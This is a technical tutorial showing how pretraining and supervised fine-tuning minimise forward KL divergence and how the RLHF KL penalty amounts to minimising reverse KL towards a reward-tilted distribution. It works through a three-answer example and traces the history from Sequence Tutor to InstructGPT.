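# KL divergence, cross-entropy and maximum likelihood in language-model training

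## Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence for a language model

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In pretraining, where a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, minimising the usual loss is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers tune the pretrained model towards answers that people prefer, a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) shows that both stages minimise a KL divergence, with the model in opposite positions in the formula. The effect of minimising it depends on which distribution is in which position and which one supplies the samples.

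In RLHF, the policy, written π, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reward is a single number for how desirable a response is, and it usually comes from a second model fitted to human preferences between answers. The reference model, π_ref, is a fixed model, normally a copy of the policy saved before tuning began. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* chapter gives much the same meanings. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, write that penalising distance from the reference model limits over-optimisation of the reward and keeps the text fluent.

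### The probability of a whole response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at around 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given a prompt and any text that has followed it so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive numbers that sum to one.

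This is only a distribution over the next token. To get the probability of a whole response y, with tokens y₁ to y_T, to a prompt x, multiply the next-token probabilities together:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1}) × p(end | x, y₁ … y_T)

The last factor is the probability of a special end symbol, which distinguishes the complete response "Paris" from longer responses that begin with "Paris". If the first token of a two-token response has probability 0.5, the second has probability 0.4 given the first, and the end symbol then has probability 0.9, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, including the end symbol. The prompt is fixed in everything below, so the formulas omit it.

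Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, already treated written language as a process that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it. He generated text this way by hand. To imitate the word pairs found in English, one can open a book at random, read until the current word appears, copy down the word after it, and repeat on another page. One of his samples begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". A current language model is the same mathematical object, but its probabilities depend on thousands of previous tokens, while those in Shannon's word-pair process depend on one word.

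Real responses are too many to list, so it helps to have a case small enough to do by hand. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with these values under the reference model:

| Answer | Reference probability | −log probability (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.204 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.609 | 2 |

The most likely answer has the lowest reward. The KL penalty has weight β = 1 relative to the reward. The rewards and β matter only once the penalty is introduced, because entropy and KL divergence depend only on the probabilities.

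### Entropy and cross-entropy

The third column of the table is a measure of surprise. An answer that was certain to come has −log probability zero, and the rarer the answer the larger the number. Entropy is the average surprise when the answers really do come from the distribution p:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where the sum runs over all responses y. Shannon showed that, up to a constant factor, this is the only formula that meets three requirements. It has to vary continuously with the probabilities. It has to grow with the number of options when all are equally likely. And when one choice breaks down into two successive choices, the total has to equal the weighted sum of the parts. He did not lean on the theorem much, remarking that the real justification of the definition would lie in what followed from it. The constant factor only fixes the unit. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and natural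 logarithms give what Shannon called natural units, now nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The entropy of the three answers is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.030 nats. The maximum for three answers is log 3 = 1.099 nats, which occurs when all three are equally likely.

Cross-entropy brings in a second distribution, q. The answers still come from p, but q now supplies the probabilities that measure the surprise:

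H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

Suppose q is a uniform model, which gives each of the three answers probability 1/3. Every answer then scores log 3, however often it occurs, so the cross-entropy is 1.099 nats. In data compression, a code designed for q gives an item y a message of length −log q(y), so cross-entropy is the average message length when that code is used for items drawn from p. Pretraining loss is a cross-entropy with the training text as p and the model as q.

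### KL divergence as the gap between them

The KL divergence from p to q is the average, over samples from p, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Subtracting entropy from cross-entropy gives exactly this:

H(p, q) − H(p) = −Σ p(y) log q(y) + Σ p(y) log p(y)
= Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] = KL(p || q)

Hence H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p || q). The entropy is the average surprise for someone who knows p exactly, and the KL divergence is the extra surprise from using q instead. For the three answers and the uniform model, the KL divergence is 1.099 − 1.030 = 0.069 nats. In maximum likelihood training, p is fixed and only q changes, so H(p) is constant and any fall in cross-entropy is an equal fall in KL divergence.

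KL divergence is named after Kullback and Leibler, who set out to generalise Shannon's definition of information in *On information and sufficiency* (1951). They wanted to use samples to tell two populations apart, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, accordingly lists "information for discrimination" and "directed divergence" among the other names for their measure. Many textbooks call it relative entropy, but Shannon used that term for the ratio of a source's entropy to the maximum it could have with the same symbols.

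KL divergence is never negative. This is not obvious from the formula, since single terms can have either sign. In the example the term for A is +0.203, while B contributes −0.032 and C −0.102. The proof uses the fact that log t is at most t − 1 for every positive t. Summing over the responses to which p gives positive probability,

−KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) [q(y) / p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − 1 ≤ 0

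The divergence is zero only when p and q are identical.

Cross-entropy can therefore never fall below entropy, so a model's average loss on real text is an upper bound on the entropy of that text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) applied this bound to English web text, using four models to measure how the average code length per character changed as the preceding context grew. The code length was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau. Shannon had interpreted his experiments, in which people guessed the next letter, as showing a levelling-off at about 100 characters.

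The bound does not separate a model's loss into entropy and KL divergence. The true entropy of English is unknown, so we cannot tell how much of the loss is KL divergence that better training might remove. The entropy of the model's own predictions is not a reliable substitute, even when it matches the loss. Scheibner and colleagues found that this entropy agreed closely with the code length at long contexts in three of four models. In the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the model's entropy was systematically lower than the code length, which means that its predictions were on average more confident than its results justified. They caution that agreement is what one would see if a model were a very good approximation to real text, but that it could also have other causes. In the example with three answers, the uniform model's own entropy and its cross-entropy on answers from the reference model are both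 1.099 nats, yet 0.069 nats of that cross-entropy is KL divergence.

### Order and zeros

The two arguments of a KL divergence are not interchangeable. With the uniform distribution first, each answer counts for one third in the average, and the result is

(1/3) × [log (0.333 / 0.5) + log (0.333 / 0.3) + log (0.333 / 0.2)] = 0.070 nats

against 0.069 the other way. The gap is tiny here because the distributions are themselves close. Where a model is being fitted to some target distribution, the two orders have names: forward KL is KL(target || model), an average over samples from the target, and reverse KL is KL(model || target), an average over samples from the model.

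Zero probabilities can make the KL divergence infinite in one direction and finite in the other. If we delete answer C from the reference model and rescale the rest, we get a truncated model in which A has probability 0.625 and B has 0.375. The KL divergence from the reference model to the truncated model is infinite, because the reference model produces C a fifth of the time and the truncated model gives it probability zero, which makes the log-ratio infinite. The divergence from the truncated model to the reference model is finite. The truncated model never produces C, and a term with p(y) = 0 counts as zero by convention, because t log t tends to zero as t does. For both A and B, the truncated probability is 1.25 times the reference probability, so the divergence is log 1.25 = 0.223 nats.

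KL(p || q) can be finite only if q gives positive probability to everything that p can produce, which is known as the support condition. Ordinary language models meet this condition because softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero, so every token in the vocabulary has a positive probability. The KL divergence between two such models over the same vocabulary is therefore always finite when responses are capped at some maximum length. But many systems do not sample from the plain softmax distribution. As Aboulalaâ describes, top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Both set the remaining probabilities to exactly zero. The text then comes from a truncated model, and KL(p || q) can be infinite when that model is q.

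### From tokens to responses

In practice the two distributions are over whole responses, while the networks give next-token probabilities. The chain rule for KL divergence connects the two levels. Because the probability of a response is a product, its log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

log [p(y) / q(y)] = Σ_t log [p(y_t | y_<t) / q(y_t | y_<t)]

Here y_<t is the prefix, meaning the tokens before position t, and the end symbol counts as a token. Now average both sides over responses from p. Once the prefix is fixed, averaging the log-ratio over the next token gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. The divergence over whole responses is therefore the expected sum of these per-token divergences:

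KL(p || q) = E_{y∼p} [ Σ_t KL( p(· | y_<t) || q(· | y_<t) ) ]

The subscript on the expectation means that the prefixes are drawn from p, the first distribution. Suppose that answer A begins with the token "Yes", while B and C both begin with "No" and differ only in their second token. The reference model gives "Yes" and "No" probability 0.5 each. The uniform model, with one third on each complete answer, gives "Yes" 1/3 and "No" 2/3. The divergence at the first token is 0.059 nats. After "No", the reference model splits 0.6 to 0.4 between B and C and the uniform model splits evenly, so the divergence at the second token is 0.020 nats. The reference model produces "No" half the time, so the total is 0.059 + 0.5 × 0.020 = 0.069, as before. Weighting the second step by the uniform model's 2/3 would give 0.072, which is not the KL divergence in either direction.

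For a real model, each per-token divergence is manageable because it is a sum over one vocabulary, but there are too many prefixes to compute it for every one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and with no limit on length the set is infinite. Amini and colleagues note that efficient exact methods exist for some very simple language models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but that we should not expect one for neural networks.

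The log-ratio for a single response is easy to compute, though, by running both models over the response, adding up the token log-probabilities under each, and subtracting. Practitioners therefore draw a batch of responses from p and average the log-ratios, or use one of several refinements of that average. In RLHF they also average over a collection of prompts. The result is correct on average but can be noisy. With the three answers, one draw from the reference model gives an estimate of 0.405 if it is A, −0.105 if it is B and −0.511 if it is C, so half of all single-draw estimates are negative, even though KL divergence cannot be. The responses must also be drawn from p. Averaging the same log-ratio over answers from the uniform model gives −0.070, which is the negative of the divergence in the other direction.

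## Maximum likelihood training as KL minimisation

Maximum likelihood is a general method for fitting probability models: among the models available, choose the one that gives the observed data the highest probability. Suppose the data are m texts, y⁽¹⁾ to y⁽ᵐ⁾, each an independent draw from the same source. A model q gives the whole dataset the probability q(y⁽¹⁾) × … × q(y⁽ᵐ⁾), and this product is the likelihood. Taking the logarithm does not change which model comes out best, and dividing by −m turns the problem into minimising the average surprise:

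L(q) = −(1/m) Σ_i log q(y⁽ⁱ⁾)

Some texts may occur more than once. Let p̂(y) be the fraction of the dataset that consists of the text y. This p̂ is the empirical distribution, and grouping identical texts gives

L(q) = −Σ_y p̂(y) log q(y) = H(p̂, q) = H(p̂) + KL(p̂ || q)

Training changes q but not H(p̂), so the model with the highest likelihood also has the lowest cross-entropy and the lowest forward KL, KL(p̂ || q). Since log q(y) is a sum over tokens, L(q) is also a sum of next-token losses, −log q(y_t | y_<t). Training code usually divides by the number of tokens instead of the number of texts, which rescales the loss without changing which model minimises it.

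Treating training blocks as independent is only an approximation. Aboulalaâ describes how developers join articles into one long stream and cut it into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens, so neighbouring blocks often come from the same article.

Suppose the training data contains ten answers to the example prompt: five A, three B and two C. The uniform model gives this dataset a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.000017. The model (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives it 0.5⁵ × 0.3³ × 0.2², or about 0.000034. No other model gives it a higher probability, because this one equals p̂ and so has a KL divergence of zero. The two likelihoods differ by a factor of 1.99, which is exp(10 × 0.069), where 10 is the number of answers and 0.069 nats is the KL divergence found earlier. The following sections use the maximum-likelihood model, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), as the reference model.

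### The gradient: model minus data

A network reaches this solution by adjusting its scores. Let answer i have score z_i, so that q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Then log q_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j), and because the p̂_i sum to one, the loss becomes

L = −Σ_i p̂_i z_i + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Differentiating the first term with respect to z_i gives −p̂_i. Differentiating the second gives exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is q_i again. So

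∂L/∂z_i = q_i − p̂_i

Amos (2026) notes in *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions* that cross-entropy and forward KL have the same gradient because they differ only by a constant. The gradient with respect to each token's logit is the model's probability for that token minus the data's.

When the three probabilities start equal, the gradient is −0.167 for A, +0.033 for B and +0.133 for C. Gradient descent moves each score in the opposite direction, so A rises, B falls slightly and C falls further. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives probabilities of 0.391, 0.320 and 0.289 and reduces the KL divergence from 0.069 to 0.030 nats. The gradient is zero only when the probabilities reach 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

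In a language model the same formula applies at every position, with the token that came next as the data. The observed token's score goes up in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other token's score goes down in proportion to its own probability. Backpropagation then carries these changes to the network's parameters. Even at the optimum, single examples still have nonzero gradients. At (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) an observed C has gradient (0.5, 0.3, −0.8), and the gradient is zero only when averaged over all ten answers. Training on small random batches therefore keeps moving the parameters around unless the learning rate shrinks.

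### The data and the source of the data

Developers want a model of the source p, the process that produced the texts, but they only have p̂. A model that fit p̂ perfectly would be useless as a language model because it would give probability zero to every text outside the corpus.

If a training corpus contains a million distinct documents of 1,000 tokens each, the empirical distribution p̂ gives each document a probability of one millionth. Its entropy is therefore log 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats per document, or 0.014 nats per token. A model q with enough capacity could reach this training loss by memorising the corpus, but its loss on any new document would then be infinite. In this extreme case of overfitting, KL(p̂ || q) goes to zero while KL(p || q) goes to infinity.

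A milder version can happen with the ten answers. If the source was in fact uniform, ten draws would split five, three and two, in some order, about a quarter of the time, so the problem would be hard to detect from the counts. The maximum-likelihood model then has a training loss of 1.030 nats but a loss of 1.169 on fresh answers, compared with 1.099 for the uniform model. The difference on fresh answers is the KL divergence of 0.070 nats found earlier with the uniform distribution as the first argument.

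The training criterion does not guarantee that a model close to p̂ is also close to p, so developers check the loss on held-out text. In practice, it helps if each text appears only once in training, because the loss on a batch, computed before the update, is then already a loss on unseen text. It also helps that, as Aboulalaâ points out, a network represents similar contexts in similar ways. What it learns from one context therefore carries over to others that never occurred in the corpus, whereas a table of counts cannot generalise in this way.

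The forward KL is also practical because we can estimate its gradient without knowing p(y), the probability that the world's writers would produce a given paragraph. The unknown log p(y) appears only in the entropy, which drops out of the gradient, so samples of their writing are enough. The reverse KL would require log p(y) for text the model generates. The f-divergences are a broad family that compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities, and *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* proves that the forward KL is the only one whose gradient can be estimated from data samples alone.

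### Why the loss never reaches zero

On text from the source, even a perfect model has an average loss equal to the entropy H(p), because the same context can continue in more than one way. In the training code, the target at each position is a single token with probability one, which has zero entropy, but the model has to give one distribution for a context before the next token is known. A model could reach zero loss on any one of the ten answers alone, but its average loss over all ten, given the same prompt, cannot be below 1.030 nats.

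Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of k means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among k tokens. Treating each answer as one token, the uniform model has a perplexity of 3 and the best model has exp(1.030) = 2.80. Perplexities are hard to compare across models with different vocabularies, because a tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces leaves more to predict at each step. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, instead of tokens, avoids this problem.

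To estimate the entropy of real text, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and fit a curve such as

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms vanish and E remains: the irreducible loss. This form comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the result of the original fit, on more than 400 models, as E ≈ 1.69 nats per token, and interprets it as the entropy of natural text. That corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4.

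The figure is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) refitted 245 of the Chinchilla measurements and obtained 1.91 with the same formula and 1.85 with a formula that lets model size and data interact. The choice of formula mattered far more on their own grid of training runs, where E was 1.75 with the Chinchilla formula and 1.14 with theirs, although both fitted the runs closely. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the measurements determine the total loss but not how much of it is a permanent floor and how much is a slowly shrinking term. On another dataset, their formula gave an E of almost zero, but they explicitly decline to conclude that there is no floor.

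Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give a more recent estimate of the entropy, using web text from August 2026. They fitted a common loss floor to 28 sets of models from five families and found 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the lowest loss among the models they tested, achieved by DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, rather than a statistical limit. The entropy cannot be higher than this loss. If the central estimate is right, KL divergence makes up only about 5% of that model's loss, compared with 22% if the entropy is at the bottom of the range. At four to five bytes per token, 0.317 nats per byte would be roughly 1.3 to 1.6 nats per token, but this is not a correction of Chinchilla's 1.69, because the text and tokenisers differ.

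Text has no single entropy. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolates the losses of several models to unlimited context. For OLMo, this gives 0.72 bits per character on web text and 1.20 on poetry. Estimates also depend on the amount of context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave their models at most 1,024 tokens, but Scheibner and colleagues saw the loss still falling at much longer contexts. A floor estimated with short contexts is therefore too high for a model that can use long ones.

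### When no model in the family fits

Real networks have a fixed size and structure, so in general no setting of their parameters reproduces p exactly. Aboulalaâ gives the standard result that, as the amount of data grows, maximum likelihood then converges to the model in the family that minimises KL(p || q). Statisticians call this model the KL projection, or information projection, of p onto the family.

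Suppose the source distribution over A, B and C is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a network always gives B and C the same score, perhaps because it cannot distinguish them. Changing the shared score affects both answers, so its gradient is the sum of their two gradients, (q_B + q_C) − (p_B + p_C). Training stops when the total probability of B and C is right, even though the split between them is wrong. The projection is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with a KL divergence of 0.010 nats that more data will not remove.

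In the Chinchilla formula, a model of fixed size trained on unlimited data still has a loss of E + a/N^α, where a/N^α estimates how far the projection is from the source. Experiments with repeated training runs are consistent with this. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of three copies of a 9.7-billion-parameter model, trained from different random seeds, which lowered the loss from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte. The estimated floor is 0.317, so most of the gap was common to all three copies and not due to chance variation in one run. Limited capacity could explain the shared gap, but so could the training data and optimiser, which were the same for all three.

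The projection depends heavily on what the loss penalises. An observed text with probability q(y) has a loss of −log q(y), which grows without limit as q(y) approaches zero. If a model gives C a probability of one in a thousand and divides the rest between A and B in the ratio five to three, its loss on the ten answers is 1.91 nats, compared with 1.030 for the best model. The loss rises to 3.29 nats if the probability of C is one in a million. If it is zero, as in the truncated model of the previous section, the loss is infinite because a single observed C makes the likelihood of the whole dataset zero.

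Giving probability to an answer that never occurs raises the loss much less than giving almost none to an answer that does. If a model gives 10% of its probability to a fourth answer, D, that never occurs, and scales the others down evenly, the loss rises by −log 0.9 = 0.105 nats. If it gives D half of the probability, the loss rises by only 0.693 nats. Maximum likelihood therefore favours models that cover everything in the data, even if they also give some probability to text that nobody would write.

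### Supervised fine-tuning is the same loss

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses worth imitating. This stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token loss. Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, describes the one change in the computation: a mask multiplies the loss by one on response tokens and by zero on prompt tokens. The prompt still conditions the predictions, but the model is not trained to produce it. For a policy π and demonstrations (x⁽ⁱ⁾, y⁽ⁱ⁾), the loss is

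L(π) = −(1/m) Σ_i log π(y⁽ⁱ⁾ | x⁽ⁱ⁾)

By the same argument, minimising it minimises the forward KL from the demonstrated responses to the policy's responses, averaged over prompts. If ten people had written the ten answers as demonstrations, the result would again be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

This kind of training lacks two things, the first of which is samples from the model itself. The loss measures each prediction after a prefix that a demonstrator wrote, but in use the model continues its own text, including its mistakes. Aboulalaâ roughly calculates that if 3% of the probability at each step lies on implausible tokens, a 500-token response is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it is conditioned on the error. That 3% adds only about 0.03 nats per token, so it hardly shows in the average loss. Developers can filter the model's own responses and add them to the training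 set, but the filtering then requires a judgement that the loss does not provide.

Maximum likelihood training also lacks information about bad responses. When C is the demonstration and the policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gradient pushes A down harder than B. This is right if A is the worse answer, but it happens only because A is more probable. The gradient would be the same if B were the worse answer, with a reward of −5. And if half the demonstrators prefer A, as they do here, the policy learns to give A half the time, whatever its reward. Lambert's account of why developers turn to reinforcement learning starts from this gap. A human preference or an automatic check gives one number for a complete response and does not identify which token should have come next, so cross-entropy has no target to fit.

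## The KL penalty in RLHF and the distribution it aims at

The most direct way to train on a reward is to maximise the policy's expected reward, E_{y∼π}[r(y)]. In the example with three answers, the best policy would then give C every time. With a real reward model, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring response, even if that score were a mistake. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

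J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The policy is the first argument of the divergence, so both terms are averages over the policy's own responses. When there are many prompts, developers also average J over them. A change that adds one nat of KL increases J only if it raises the expected reward by more than β.

The unchanged reference model has an expected reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.700 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.700. A policy that always gives the best answer, C, has a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.2) = 1.609 nats. With β = 1, its objective is therefore 2 − 1.609 = 0.391, which is lower than that of the untrained reference model.

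Implementations usually fold the penalty into the reward of each response:

R(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

J is the average of R over the policy's responses, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. Unusually, R depends on the policy, so the value of R for a given response changes during training.

### Cross-entropy minus entropy

The identity H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p || q) splits the penalty into two parts:

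KL(π || π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The first part is a cross-entropy, like the pretraining loss, but the samples come from the policy being trained and the probabilities from the fixed reference model. Lowering it moves the policy towards responses that are likely under the reference model. The second part is the policy's entropy, which enters J with a positive sign and so favours policies that spread their probability over more responses.

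Without the entropy term, each response would have a fixed score, r(y) + β log π_ref(y), and the best policy would always give the response with the highest score. With β = 1, the scores are −0.693 for A, −0.204 for B and 0.391 for C, so the policy would always answer C. Above about β = 2.18, it would always answer A. No value of β would make a mixture better than the best single answer.

### From melodies to InstructGPT

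*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used this objective to tune recurrent neural networks that generated melodies and molecules. The objective comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. The networks had first been trained on data by maximum likelihood, but their melodies wandered without a theme. Rules of music theory could supply a reward, but nobody can write down everything that makes a melody good. Earlier methods had used maximum likelihood only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrote. Jaques and colleagues instead penalised divergence from a fixed copy of the pretrained network.

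They also tried a simpler version that added the pretrained network's log-probability to the reward and left out the entropy term. As in the calculation above, its optimum was deterministic, so they had to get variety by sampling from a softmax over the learned action values. Listeners rated the tuned melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's, and more of the generated molecules were valid.

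Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, with a reward model fitted to people's choices among four responses. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it was part of the task definition. People judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

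Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training:

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

Here e_t is the relative gap between the current KL and the target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. β rises by up to 2% per update when the KL is above the target and falls by up to 2% when it is below. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, with continuations of about 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical response from the policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

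Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the penalty to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. Their reference model was the model after supervised fine-tuning, and they applied the penalty token by token, which gives the same total. Tuning made the model worse at several public language benchmarks, so they added a third term:

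J(π) + γ E_{x∼pretraining text}[log π(x)]

The new term is a log-likelihood, so maximising it minimises the forward KL from the pretraining text to the policy. The full objective therefore contains KL divergences in both directions, one averaged over the policy's responses and the other over text from the corpus. Raising β instead reduced the reward a lot and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD, two reading-comprehension benchmarks. A likely reason is that the penalty only measures changes in responses to the training prompts. The log-likelihood term covers other text, and it affects the responses only because the same network models both.

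According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL penalty towards a reference model is still the most popular regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. The penalty is less standard for reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks of the answer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a healthy run with verifiable rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model with no KL penalty (β = 0). In *Echo Chamber* (2025), small models trained on mathematics performed about as well with β = 0 as with the default of 0.001.

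### The tilted distribution

The objective looks like a compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model. It can also be written as a divergence from one particular distribution, which reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This is the tilted distribution, and the partition function Z makes its probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting this into the divergence from the policy to π* gives

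KL(π || π*) = Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β + log Z]
= KL(π || π_ref) − E_{y∼π}[r(y)]/β + log Z

The first two terms on the last line are −J(π)/β. Rearranging,

J(π) = β [log Z − KL(π || π*)]

Since log Z does not depend on the policy, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π || π*). That divergence is zero only when π = π*, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum and the highest possible value of J is β log Z. The proof requires Z to be finite, which holds whenever rewards are bounded. Each prompt has its own Z and π*.

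For the three answers with β = 1, the calculation is short:

| Answer | π_ref | exp(reward) | Product | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.793 | 1 |

The tilted distribution π* has an expected reward of 1.350 and a KL divergence of 0.323 nats from the reference model. Its objective is 1.350 − 0.323 = 1.027, which equals log 2.793. For the unchanged reference model, the objective is 0.700 and the divergence to π* is 0.327, which also add up to 1.027. Training minimises the divergence to π*, which would fall from 0.327 to zero at the optimum, while the KL penalty would rise from zero to 0.323.

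The penalty at the optimum is a cross-entropy of 1.327 minus an entropy of 1.004. For the reference model, both are 1.030. Nearly all of the penalty therefore comes from giving answers that are less likely under the reference model, rather than from a loss of entropy.

The result also gives the highest expected reward possible at a given KL divergence from the reference model. No policy within 0.323 nats of the reference model can have an expected reward above 1.350, because its objective would then exceed the maximum. To check their training on a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated this limit at each KL by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, their policies were still well below the limit, though longer training closed most of the gap. A real training run may therefore stop before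 it reaches the tilted distribution, which is the optimum of the objective.

### What the reward and β change

Dividing the tilted probabilities of two responses cancels Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

Under the reference model, C is 0.4 times as likely as A. The reward difference of 2 multiplies this ratio by e², or 7.389, so C is 2.96 times as likely as A under π*. Only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not π*. Ouyang and colleagues made such a shift so that the demonstrations scored zero on average.

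Doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β, so a value of β means little unless one also knows the spread of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference model.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. For example, if two solutions pass an automatic check and one was ten times as likely as the other before training, it is still ten times as likely at the optimum. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability however high its reward.

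The optimum for the three answers moves with β as follows:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.762 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.915 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.609 |

As β grows without limit, exp(r/β) tends to 1 for every response and the optimum approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward. If B also had a reward of 2, B and C would end with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, in the same ratio as under the reference model. At exactly β = 0, however, every split between B and C has the same expected reward, so the objective has no unique optimum.

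### Pretraining, fine-tuning and RLHF compared

Lambert derives the maximum-likelihood and RLHF results side by side, with the target first for supervised fine-tuning and second for reinforcement learning. The stages also differ in what developers can obtain from the target:

| Stage | Target | Divergence minimised | Source of samples | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The process that produced the text | Forward: KL(target \|\| model) | The training corpus | Samples, but no probabilities |
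| Supervised fine-tuning | The demonstrators' responses | Forward: KL(target \|\| model) | The demonstrations | Samples, but no probabilities |
| RLHF | The tilted distribution π* | Reverse: KL(model \|\| target) | The current policy | Scores for any response, but no ready samples |

In RLHF, developers can compute log π*(y) for any response y, up to the constant log Z, by adding r(y)/β to log π_ref(y). However, they don't have responses sampled from π*. Reverse KL suits this case because it uses samples from the model and needs only their scores under the target.

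The log Z term does not affect training because it drops out of the gradient, as the entropy of the text does in maximum likelihood. Calculating Z exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so developers normally do not know its value and cannot tell from the objective alone how far the policy is from the optimum.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the tilted distribution explains why the penalty is there. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and normalises the result. The tilted distribution has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

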